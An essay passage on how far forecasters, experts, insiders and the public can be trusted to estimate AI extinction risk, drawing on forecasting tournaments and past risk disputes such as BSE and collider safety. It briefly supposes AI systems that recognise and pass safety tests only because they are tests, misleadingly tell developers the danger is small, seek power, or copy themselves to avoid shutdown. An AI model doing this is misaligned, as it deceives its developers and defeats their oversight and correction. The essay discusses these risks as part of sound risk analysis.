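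Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Few people today could check a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there on the day could check it by looking up. If an astronomer's earlier predictions keep coming true, laypeople have good reason to trust the ones they can't check yet. Nobody can build such a record on human extinction, so a layperson has to look at forecasters' records on other questions and decide how relevant they are.

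A later philosophical paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, questions whether laypeople who try to settle disputes between experts will reliably end up with better-justified beliefs. This warning is reasonable for AI, where the arguments, the numbers and the prizes don't clearly favour either side.

### What experience can teach

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, examines when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals whose quick decisions were often excellent. They had expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions. The expert must work in an environment regular enough to provide reliable cues, and must have learned those cues through long practice with prompt, clear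 feedback.

Nurses who care for newborns can meet both conditions. Some notice a dangerous infection before the blood test shows it, because they have seen many sick babies and soon find out whether they were right. Stock pickers don't meet the conditions, since a share's price should already reflect any publicly known sign that it will rise.

Long-term political forecasting is no better. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts' long-range predictions were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the subject more than the experts, because history depends on accidents that nobody can foresee. As an example, they ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

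Human extinction caused by AI meets neither condition. It has never happened, so nobody has been able to learn which signs come before it, and if it did happen, a forecaster who had underestimated the risk would not be alive to learn from the error. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), by Tetlock and two co-authors, calls the subject "an extreme-stakes domain with slow accuracy feedback".

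The feedback that does arrive may be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true. AI developers could be falsely reassured if a model passes its safety tests only because it recognises them as tests.

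Kahneman and Klein wrote about intuition, but someone could try to estimate p(doom) by careful argument instead. Joseph Carlsmith did this more thoroughly than most. He still had to judge the probability of each premise, though, and he found his overall estimate unstable.

Confidence in an estimate does not make up for a lack of feedback. Kahneman and Klein say that people often feel sure because their information fits together well, even when it is poor. Someone who is certain of either doom or safety may just have a consistent story.

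### Experts on parts of the problem

Many professionals have skill at some of their tasks and little at others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may judge unpaid invoices well but be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. An AI takeover would involve machine learning, computer security, biology, politics and perhaps war, and no profession covers them all. The table applies the idea of fractionated expertise to the main steps in Carlsmith's argument.

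| Question | Who has relevant experience | When they find out if they were right |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI outperform the best people at science, strategy and persuasion? | Insiders and AI researchers | Within months or years |
| Will companies deploy it despite safety doubts? | Insiders and people who study companies and regulation | Within months or years |
| Will it seek power that nobody meant it to have? | AI safety researchers | Early for weak systems, perhaps too late for strong ones |
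| Could it defeat people who tried to stop it? | Specialists in security, biology and defence | Only from exercises and smaller attacks |
| Would the loss of human control be permanent? | Nobody | Never in time to be useful |

Everyone's experience becomes less useful as the argument moves towards extinction. An engineer at OpenAI may be the best person to ask what next year's model will do, but has no special knowledge of whether governments could shut it down.

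**Insiders** have the earliest access to new models. People at OpenAI and Anthropic bet early that larger language models would keep getting more capable, and they were largely right, though many academics doubted it. But insiders can misjudge even their own work, and METR gave very little weight to what Anthropic's staff said about how much AI had sped up their work.

Insiders' money, reputations and friendships may bias them towards thinking that their work is important, and perhaps that it is safe. Nobody has systematically scored their public predictions, so people tend to judge them by a few famous hits and misses, such as Hinton's failed forecast about radiologists. He was working part-time at Google when he made it, and knew much more about neural networks than about radiology.

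**Academic AI researchers** understand the methods and usually depend less on any one company, but they learn about the most capable systems later. Their record on timing is not encouraging. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2060. That date moved to 2047 in the next survey and 2042 in the one after. Well-calibrated forecasters should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, so two moves earlier suggest, but don't prove, that researchers had been underestimating AI progress. There is no comparable way to test their estimates of extinction risk.

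**AI safety researchers** know the arguments about alignment best, and many of them test AI systems for deception and power-seeking. Some of their warnings came well before good evidence, such as the warning that AI would learn to tell tests from real use, which models now increasingly do. But correctly predicting how AI could go wrong doesn't show that they can estimate the odds of disaster. A doctor can correctly predict a drug's side effect and still be badly wrong about how many patients will die from it. Safety researchers also tend to enter the field already worried, and they share funders, friends and reading lists, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

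### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Superforecasters have proved their accuracy on other subjects, mostly over periods of up to two years, but they usually know less about AI than specialists do. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the two groups in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, and published the results in July 2023.

The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, biology, nuclear weapons or existential risk in general. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions online in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the next stage, in which each team of superforecasters merged with a team of experts, debated again and submitted new forecasts. That report treats the results as the gold standard for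 forecasting biological catastrophes, but warns that they could still be wrong.

It is difficult to pay people for accurate forecasts about 2100, especially forecasts of human extinction, so for questions beyond 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting other participants' answers. If participants expect the others to reason well, working out the truth should be a good way to predict those answers. Participants could also earn bonuses for explanations that others found persuasive.

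In an earlier experiment, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts about as accurate as those from ordinary scoring. But it can also reward people for knowing how their friends think. Superforecasters did better than experts under reciprocal scoring mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasting with one another.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the groups' median forecasts for all causes combined. These appear below with the forecasts for AI alone. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction included a fall in population to below 5,000.

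| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts only) |

The AI experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. Both groups were estimating the probability that nearly everyone dies. AI Impacts' questions also cover "permanent and severe disempowerment", so answers to them should be higher.

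Part of the gap came from different expectations about AI progress. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered gave 1%, compared with the 0.225% they had given in the tournament for extinction caused by AI. The AI experts gave 6%, compared with 2%. The comparison is rough because the later question covered extinction from any cause. Even so, superforecasters who became convinced that AGI was coming soon would probably give a much higher estimate than the headline figure of 0.38%, though still a lower one than the experts.

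People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Knowing about neural networks can't explain why someone would expect a deadlier nuclear war, so some of the disagreement may come from different views of how fragile civilisation is, or even from temperament.

Who joined and who dropped out could also have affected the results. Readers of the announcement pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. If the least worried experts found the subject least interesting and left first, those who remained would be unusually worried.

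Few participants changed their minds. Some later complained of slow written exchanges with mostly anonymous teammates, so better conversations might have changed more. Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation, that people looked for evidence to confirm their views when events were unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they report that the people most convinced of AI's dangers made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried the other participants were.

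That pattern also has a more innocent explanation. Someone who fears future systems much more than present ones, as Evan Hubinger does, would naturally make moderate forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for later. But these participants also overestimated other people's worry, which is harder to excuse and suggests that they had mostly been talking to people who agreed with them.

### Which forecasts came true

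By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had given to the results that AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition maths problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
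| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results depended on language models improving faster than expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. A ratio between two and four is therefore a safer guide to how much the results favour the experts than the ratio of about 65 to 1 obtained by treating them as independent and multiplying.

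Both superforecasters and experts expected too much from green technology. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts in these fields tended to expect faster technological change than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about carbon capture.

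Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The typical member of either group did not beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which helped the formulas. The median of many people's forecasts was far more accurate than an individual's forecast, but not clearly better than extending the trend.

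The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term estimates to trust. They found no significant correlation between short-term accuracy and views on any long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried about AI than the least accurate quarter.

That finding removes one simple reason to prefer either the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3%, but it doesn't show that the two figures are equally good. The test was weak, because a person can do well on questions that reward predicting little change and still be bad at foreseeing a sudden one. More questions close in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

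The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts to forecast AI progress, and its members may be making the same mistake. In spring 2026, both the panel and superforecasters expected the longest 80% time horizon to grow only slightly by the end of the year. If it instead doubled every seven months from METR's latest measurement at the time, it would reach about 6.7 hours by the end of December, nearly twice what either group expected.

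Superforecasters seem to have learned from their errors. In 2022 they were more doubtful than experts about AI progress. By 2026 they expected faster progress than experts did, but were more optimistic about AI's effects. Underestimating AI progress may therefore explain less of their calm than the 2022 results suggest.

### What the public can add

The institute also put the tournament's short-term questions to educated members of the public, whose typical score would have placed them around the third percentile of tournament participants. The public's numerical estimates of the probability of extinction are even less reliable. In one of the institute's experiments, the median answer was 5% with one form of the question and one in 15 million when the question gave examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds.

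This is a poor basis for estimating p(doom), but ordinary people know things about AI that its developers may not. A nurse knows whether colleagues check a sepsis alert or ignore it, and an office worker knows whether anyone reads the AI's work before approving it. Their experience could improve estimates of how carefully people will supervise AI, which affects the chance of losing control of it. Surveys don't collect this information if they only ask people how likely extinction is.

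The public's main bias is probably towards whatever has been in the news. It has less of a stake in AI companies than insiders do and no professional reputation to protect, but lacking those motives for error doesn't give people the knowledge to estimate the probability.

### Whether a p(doom) means anything

If no group has shown that it can estimate the risk, perhaps nobody should try. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for this view in a 2024 essay arguing that estimates of AI's existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways to justify a probability estimate.

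Forecasters can estimate a probability by counting how often similar things have happened, as insurers do with house fires. For AI, people don't agree on which past events are similar. Those who choose the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived will get a very different answer from those who choose the spread of electricity.

A forecaster can also work from a well-tested theory. Physicists can calculate where an asteroid is going because they understand gravity, but nobody has a comparable theory of how superintelligence would behave or how governments would respond to it.

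The remaining option is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept can work well when forecasters have a record on similar questions. They argue that nobody has such a record here, so a p(doom) is a feeling expressed as a number, and governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of it. They maintain this position in their later essays on AI as a normal technology. Hinton is far more worried than they are, but he too has described his own estimate of 10% to 20% as a gut feeling.

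Rare events make forecasting skill especially hard to measure. Imagine that one forecaster gives each of a long series of unrelated disasters a 3% chance, as the AI experts did for extinction caused by AI, and another gives each a 0.38% chance, as the superforecasters did. If none of the first *n* disasters happens, the evidence favours the lower forecaster by a factor of

(0.9962 / 0.97)ⁿ.

This factor reaches ten after about 86 possible disasters have failed to happen. Researchers could collect that many questions about other unlikely events, and the institute is working on better methods for forecasting them. The researchers would learn who is good at estimating small probabilities in general, but they would still have to assume that the skill carried over to AI.

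Even an unreliable p(doom) is meaningful, because it implies what risks and sacrifices the person who gives it should accept if they mean it. Someone who says 20% and opposes spending anything on safety needs to explain why, and so does someone who says 0.1% and wants to ban AI research. Two people who both call the risk "serious" can also discover, by comparing numbers, that their estimates differ by a factor of 200.

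Defenders of these estimates also reply that refusing to give one doesn't avoid making one. Suppose a proposed safety rule would cost the United States $10 billion and cut the risk of human extinction by a tenth. At the $10 million per life that US agencies use, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. The rule is then worth its cost if

0.1 × *p* × $3.4 quadrillion > $10 billion,

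which is true whenever the risk, *p*, is above about 0.003%, or one in 34,000. If a government rejects the rule because extinction is too unlikely, it is acting as though the chance were lower than that, even if no official has ever written a number down.

The reply is correct, but the decision shows only that the government's implicit estimate is below a threshold, and the government may have other reasons, such as doubting that the rule would cut the risk at all. The "tenth" in this example is as much a guess as any p(doom). Narayanan and Kapoor can also point to policies, such as protecting hospitals from cyberattacks, that are worth adopting whatever the risk of extinction.

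Their approach works less well when the government has to decide whether to allow the training of a much more powerful system. Neither choice is right for every p(doom), and saying the probability is unknown doesn't make either one the safe default.

In many other cases, a rough estimate is enough. Both 0.38% and 3% are more than a hundred times the threshold in the example, so someone who accepted the example's other assumptions could support the rule without knowing whether the superforecasters or the experts were right. Precision matters more for expensive measures such as a long ban, which one figure might justify and the other might not. Giving a range, or separating evidence from ignorance as Andrew Lohn does, would show which decisions the uncertainty affects.

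### Whether AI could make better forecasts

AI systems could build a track record much faster than people can. A program can answer thousands of questions about events that happened after its training ended, so that it can't have memorised the answers. The language models of 2023 often did little better than chance on such questions and were badly overconfident, but later ones have improved.

Kahneman and Klein report that simple formulas often beat professionals when the available clues are weak, mostly because a formula treats every case consistently. This is an older reason to expect machines to help. But they add that building a formula requires many similar cases, a reliable measure of the outcome, and conditions that will not soon change. None of these is available for extinction caused by AI, so an AI forecaster would have the same trouble as a human one.

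It would also do poorly on some of Goldman's other tests. A language model learns about AI risk largely from what people have written, so if it gives a p(doom) of 5%, it may only be repeating the surveys. And if the people worried about alignment are right, a highly capable AI with unintended goals could have a reason to tell its developers that the danger is small, which would make its answer least trustworthy when they most needed to know.

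AI forecasts would be more useful on questions that will be settled sooner, such as the 2023 debate's question of whether, by 2030, an AI will be able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. People could check the AI's forecast against the result, and could first ask it many related questions to see how far to trust it.

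## Earlier disputes over catastrophic risk, and who should decide

Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, but people have disagreed about other possible disasters, and some of those disputes have since been settled. These few cases can't show how often experts or the public are right, but they do show what experts based their reassurances on, both when those reassurances proved sound and when they didn't.

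### Whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might fuse hydrogen nuclei in air and water, and that the reaction might then consume the whole atmosphere (Hackaday, *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire*, 2023). Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, thought it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity (quoted in Inside Science, *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

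Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin compared how fast a nuclear reaction in the air would produce energy with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. If the losses are always larger, the reaction dies out. In their report, which Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released, they deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react with one another about 16 times as readily as neutrons react with nitrogen at the measured peak. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature.

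The three physicists wrote that "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" made further work highly desirable. Hans Bethe, who led the wartime laboratory's theorists, recalled the result as more certain. In a 1991 interview that undefined314 quotes on the website Physics Forums, he said Konopinski had helped to show that ignition was "incredibly impossible".

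The report dates from 1946, a year after the first test, so the people who approved the test must have relied on earlier calculations. Nobody outside the project could check those calculations. A few physicists judged the danger and their superiors went ahead in secret, so everyone else shared the risk without knowing about it.

The reassurance was right, and there was good reason to trust it, because the physicists had a tested theory of how hot matter loses energy and a margin for error to cover what they didn't know. But in 1954, physicists at the same laboratory predicted that a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo would yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that the designers understood the theory but had left the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, out of their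 model.

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to stop some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different species. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. Researchers largely complied with the request. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to work out how to resume the experiments.

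Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA had almost no measurements of the danger, so they ranked experiments by their best guess of the risk and proposed stricter containment for the riskier ones. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They thought a few experiments should not go ahead yet. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded, and began relaxing the rules within a few years.

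Recombinant DNA has given people with diabetes a reliable supply of human insulin, and nobody has traced an epidemic to it. No disaster followed when regulators loosened the rules, so strict containment can't be the main reason for the good safety record, and the worst fears now look exaggerated. But the precautions did little harm beyond delaying some work, and regulators could relax them as biologists learned more.

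Biologists could learn a lot about ordinary bacteria by studying weakened ones in a sealed room, but developers may learn much less from testing an AI that can recognise when it is being tested.

### British assurances about beef

Vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease, in British cattle in 1986. Scientists judged the danger to people mainly by analogy with scrapie, a similar disease that sheep had carried for more than two centuries without apparently harming anyone who ate them. In 1989 a government working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood concluded that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong.

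Ministers banned the cattle feed that was spreading BSE and later banned the most dangerous offal from human food, though officials enforced the rules poorly. Ministers also kept telling people that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of the cameras. The same year, a cat died of a similar disease, which suggested that BSE could cross between species in ways scrapie had not.

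The BSE Inquiry (*Findings and Conclusions*, 2000) found that the government had not hidden the growing evidence against the scrapie theory, but had never told the public that it had come to think human infection more likely. In 2001, Nick Brown, then agriculture minister, told the Commons that ministers in an earlier government had known of civil servants' concerns about human health since February 1988 (Hansard, 2001).

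In March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably caused a new human brain disease, variant CJD, so the experts who had reassured the public were wrong. The most frightening forecasts were also wrong. Some later projections allowed for more than 100,000 deaths, but the disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

According to The Independent, the inquiry advised that "uncertainty can justify action" and that expert committees should not water down their assessment of a risk for fear of alarming people. By that standard, Evan Hubinger was right to publish his 10% estimate if he believed it, whether or not it is accurate.

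### Genetically modified food

When genetically modified (GM) crops went on sale in the 1990s, many people feared that eating them would cause allergies, cancer or other illnesses. The fear of allergies had some basis. Researchers testing a soybean with a gene from the Brazil nut found that it could set off nut allergies, and its developer abandoned it before it went on sale.

Regulators looked at much the same evidence and made different decisions. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration decided to treat most genetically modified (GM) foods like other foods. The European Union required approval and labels, and it approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. The public and scientists disagreed too. In 2014 the Pew Research Center found that 88% of members of a large American scientific society thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults.

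Under the two policies, Americans ate a lot of GM food for two decades while western Europeans ate little. In 2016 the US National Academies compared trends in cancer, obesity, allergies and other conditions in both regions and found no sign that GM food had made Americans ill. Such a comparison could miss a small or slow effect, but it would probably have revealed a large one.

The European Environment Agency was more cautious. In a 2013 report quoted by The Nature Institute, it warned that weak standards for assessing GM crops could lead to a repeat of the mistakes made with asbestos, benzene and BSE. So far, the evidence has mostly gone against the fear that eating GM food is harmful. Those health comparisons can't show whether people were right to worry about herbicides or about a few companies controlling seeds.

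### How often alarms prove false

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of that same 2013 report, Hansen and Tickner tested a claim often made by people who oppose precautions, that regulators keep acting on imaginary dangers. Of 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, they found only four that were genuine, meaning that regulators had acted and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the suspected risk did not exist.

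| How Hansen and Tickner classified the case | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | saccharin |

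The count of four false alarms out of 88 cases is weaker evidence about public fear than it seems. The fear that the MMR vaccine caused autism was groundless and led some British parents to leave their children unvaccinated, but it isn't counted as a false alarm here because no government restricted the vaccine. The 32 unsettled cases matter even more. Excluding the 24 cases in the other three categories, false alarms make up 4 of the remaining 64 cases (6%) if every unsettled risk turns out to be real, and 36 of the 64 (56%) if none does.

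Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the study for calling risks "real" without evidence of harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. The study may also have classed some real risks as unsettled. Its 2013 list still puts BSE and variant CJD in that category, although variant CJD had by then killed more than 170 people in Britain. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

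The way they found the cases is also a problem. They searched for terms such as "health scares", interviewed experts, and took most of the 88 from a few works by people who had written about overreaction. Those writers may have picked the most famous disputes and left out many minor false alarms that nobody complained about. So the study shows that critics of regulation often cite bad examples, but it can't show what share of all warnings are false. It also can't support the conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers, because the agency compiled its reports to collect missed dangers.

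Experts raised one of the four genuine false alarms. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate every American. About 40 million people were vaccinated, the epidemic never came, and the programme led to some deaths.

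Vaccination may still have been a reasonable bet. The programme was to cost $135 million, and the 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. A vaccine that could prevent half of such a loss was worth buying if the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%, ignoring any harm the vaccine might do. The committee's worse mistake was never properly discussing one member's suggestion to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic.

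### When an argument for safety may itself be wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, all then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a general formula for the problem that John Holdren saw in reactor safety studies. An estimate gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound, so the actual probability has another part:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument unsound) × P(unsound)

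They applied this to particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that a collider might produce a black hole, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical speck of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, many of them more violent, without destroying the Moon.

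An influential version of that argument used about 30 steps to put the risk from a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument has about a 0.3% chance of containing one. The overall risk then depends on how likely disaster would be if the argument failed, which nobody knows. The table uses the two-in-a-billion limit as the estimate and tries three values for this unknown probability.

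| Chance of disaster if the argument is unsound | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| One in a thousand | About 3 in a million |
| One in a million | About 5 in a billion |
| One in a billion | About 2 in a billion |

In the first row, nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the physicists made a mistake, while in the last row a mistake hardly matters. A critic therefore can't rely on the bare possibility of error, and has to give some reason to think the collider would be dangerous if the physicists' argument were set aside. Otherwise the same reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer this objection by saying that, because there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

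The Brookhaven argument did have a gap. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark noticed that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however often other planets were destroyed. The Earth's survival was therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. By then the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected argument lowered the limit on the risk to one in a trillion per year, so finding a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily raise the estimated risk.

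Several independent arguments are more reliable than one long one. Physicists argued that any black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would evaporate at once. If those theories were wrong, the black holes would probably keep an electric charge, and similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have caused visible harm. If that argument also failed, dense stars would have captured such black holes and died much younger than astronomers observe. Three independent arguments, each with a 1% chance of failure, would all fail together only once in a million times, but a shared mistaken assumption would make this more likely.

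No set of arguments supports the most extreme figures, because the chance that a physicist has made an arithmetic error is far larger. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who helped to write that safety analysis, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

The same uncertainty applies to arguments for danger. Suppose somebody has an argument that superintelligence would be 95% likely to kill everyone, and you think there is a 40% chance that it contains a serious flaw. If you would put the risk at 5% without the argument, your overall estimate should be

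0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 5% = 59%.

That is still alarming, but far from near-certainty. Allowing for error in an argument moves very low or very high estimates towards whatever you would believe without it. Most people would start out believing that a collider experiment was harmless, but with AI they disagree about the starting point too, as the two sides in the 2023 forecasting debate did.

### Estimating a risk and accepting it

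To judge whether the Large Hadron Collider should run, Ord and colleagues needed a limit on acceptable expected deaths, which no physicist could supply. They used 1,000 as an illustration. The world then had about 6.5 billion people, so this limit allows about a 1.5 in ten million chance of destroying the Earth. Someone who thought it outrageous to accept 1,000 expected deaths for knowledge of particle physics could agree with every calculation and still want the collider left off.

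The economist Talbot Page showed how such a judgement sets the standard of proof. In his analysis, which a National Academies report describes, a regulator compares the cost of missing a real danger with the cost of a false alarm. If *M* is the first cost, *F* the second and *p* the probability that the danger is real, precaution has the lower expected cost when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

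Suppose two officials agree that a danger has a 5% chance of being real. One thinks missing a real danger would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so she acts on any probability above 1%, while the other thinks it would be nine times as bad, so he acts only above 10%. More research on the probability might lead them to the same decision, but it wouldn't show which of them had weighed the losses correctly.

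Some philosophers doubt that experts can separate the two judgements. They argue that a scientist who declares a substance safe has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that this should depend on how bad a mistake would be. MacGillivray (2019) rejects this argument and defends value-neutral risk assessment. One way to be neutral is to report the probability and the uncertainty and let someone else decide what counts as safe.

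That is harder than it sounds. The physicists who studied atmospheric ignition deliberately exaggerated the danger, which was sensible because they wanted to know whether they could rule it out even under worst-case assumptions. If they had found that the air might burn, their figures would have been a poor guide to how likely that was. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, complains that US agencies build such policy choices into their risk estimates and so misstate the benefits of regulation. Readers can at least correct for a cautious assumption when the experts disclose it, as they did in the ignition report.

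Decision-makers may also have to act before anyone has a reliable probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers including Roger Boisjoly had warned against launching in the cold, though they had no large trials from which to estimate a failure rate. The uncertainty was the same whether the shuttle launched or was delayed. The paper also answers the worry that anyone could stop anything by claiming a tiny chance of a vast disaster. It recommends considering who is raising the concern, and notes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

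### The case for letting the public decide

Those who want the public to decide argue from consent. A surgeon knows more than her patient about the risks of an operation, but the patient decides whether to have it. Similarly, an AI developer may know far more than a truck driver about neural networks, but that doesn't make the developer a better judge of how much danger the driver's children should face in return for faster medical research.

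Labels on GM food let people who disagreed make different choices. Nobody can opt out of the consequences of superintelligence, so a collective decision has to replace individual consent. If voters survive a government's bad decision about the risk, they can remove that government, but they cannot remove the head of a private company. People outside the industry, such as the nurses and office workers in the last section, also know things that matter to the decision.

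Literal consent from everyone is impossible, though. If each of eight billion people had a veto, any one of them could block a technology. Someone dying of a disease that AI might help cure could equally veto a ban, since it would expose her to a risk she didn't choose. Majority voting avoids this deadlock by letting most people impose a danger on the rest. An American majority would also decide for Kenyans and Indonesians, and future generations can't vote in any election.

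Voters' answers can depend on which choices a pollster offers, as they do on pausing AI. That is a reason to give people time and information before asking them, but not to let engineers decide how much risk is acceptable, since engineers may have given that question just as little thought.

### The case for experts and delegated authority

Elected governments already leave many decisions about safety to specialists. Voters don't approve individual medicines or inspect aircraft, and would probably do both badly. A specialist agency can read confidential data, act within days and apply the same standard to every company. It can also protect people from dangers few have heard of.

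Delegation works best when politicians or a public body set the standard and experts judge whether a project meets it. In 1986, for example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying suddenly in an accident. Engineers can argue about whether a plant meets the goal without deciding how safe is safe enough. Superhuman AI has no such agreed standard, and estimates of its risk are so uncertain that a developer could probably find an expert to say it had met almost any standard.

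People who assess a risk need independence as much as expertise. When BSE appeared, one British ministry was responsible for both farmers' interests and much of food safety. In 2000 the government gave food safety to a separate agency. Many of the physicists who assessed collider safety belonged to the field that wanted to run the experiments. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess a risk objectively and another attack its conclusions. An AI company that judges its own models has the same conflict of interest, with much more money at stake.

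### Combining analysis with deliberation

In 1996 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, proposed a way to use both kinds of judgement. Its report *Understanding Risk* advises agencies to involve the people with a stake in a decision before experts begin their analysis. It says that some of the worst decisions went wrong at that stage, before the analysis, because experts went on to spend years answering a question that other people did not think was the important one.

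Under this plan, officials, specialists and affected people first agree on what they need to know. The specialists do the analysis, then everyone discusses what it means and which assumptions are realistic. The specialists may then do more analysis in response. The council wanted agencies to get the science right and to "get the right science". For example, an AI company might ask whether its new model can build a weapon, while the public wants to know who could switch the model off and whether they would.

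The council wanted this discussion to come before any plan, whereas in ordinary public consultation an agency announces a plan and then lets people comment on it. Experts would be present throughout and treat the other participants as equals. The council also thought that agencies should justify leaving people out, and should sometimes pay the costs of those who couldn't otherwise take part. Representatives could stand in for large groups, and routine decisions could follow a simple standard procedure.

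The plan has limits for AI. It may improve understanding of a risk without producing agreement on whether to take it, and someone must still decide. It is also slow, while AI companies release new models every few months. Much of the evidence is secret, so a public panel would have had to trust what METR said about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

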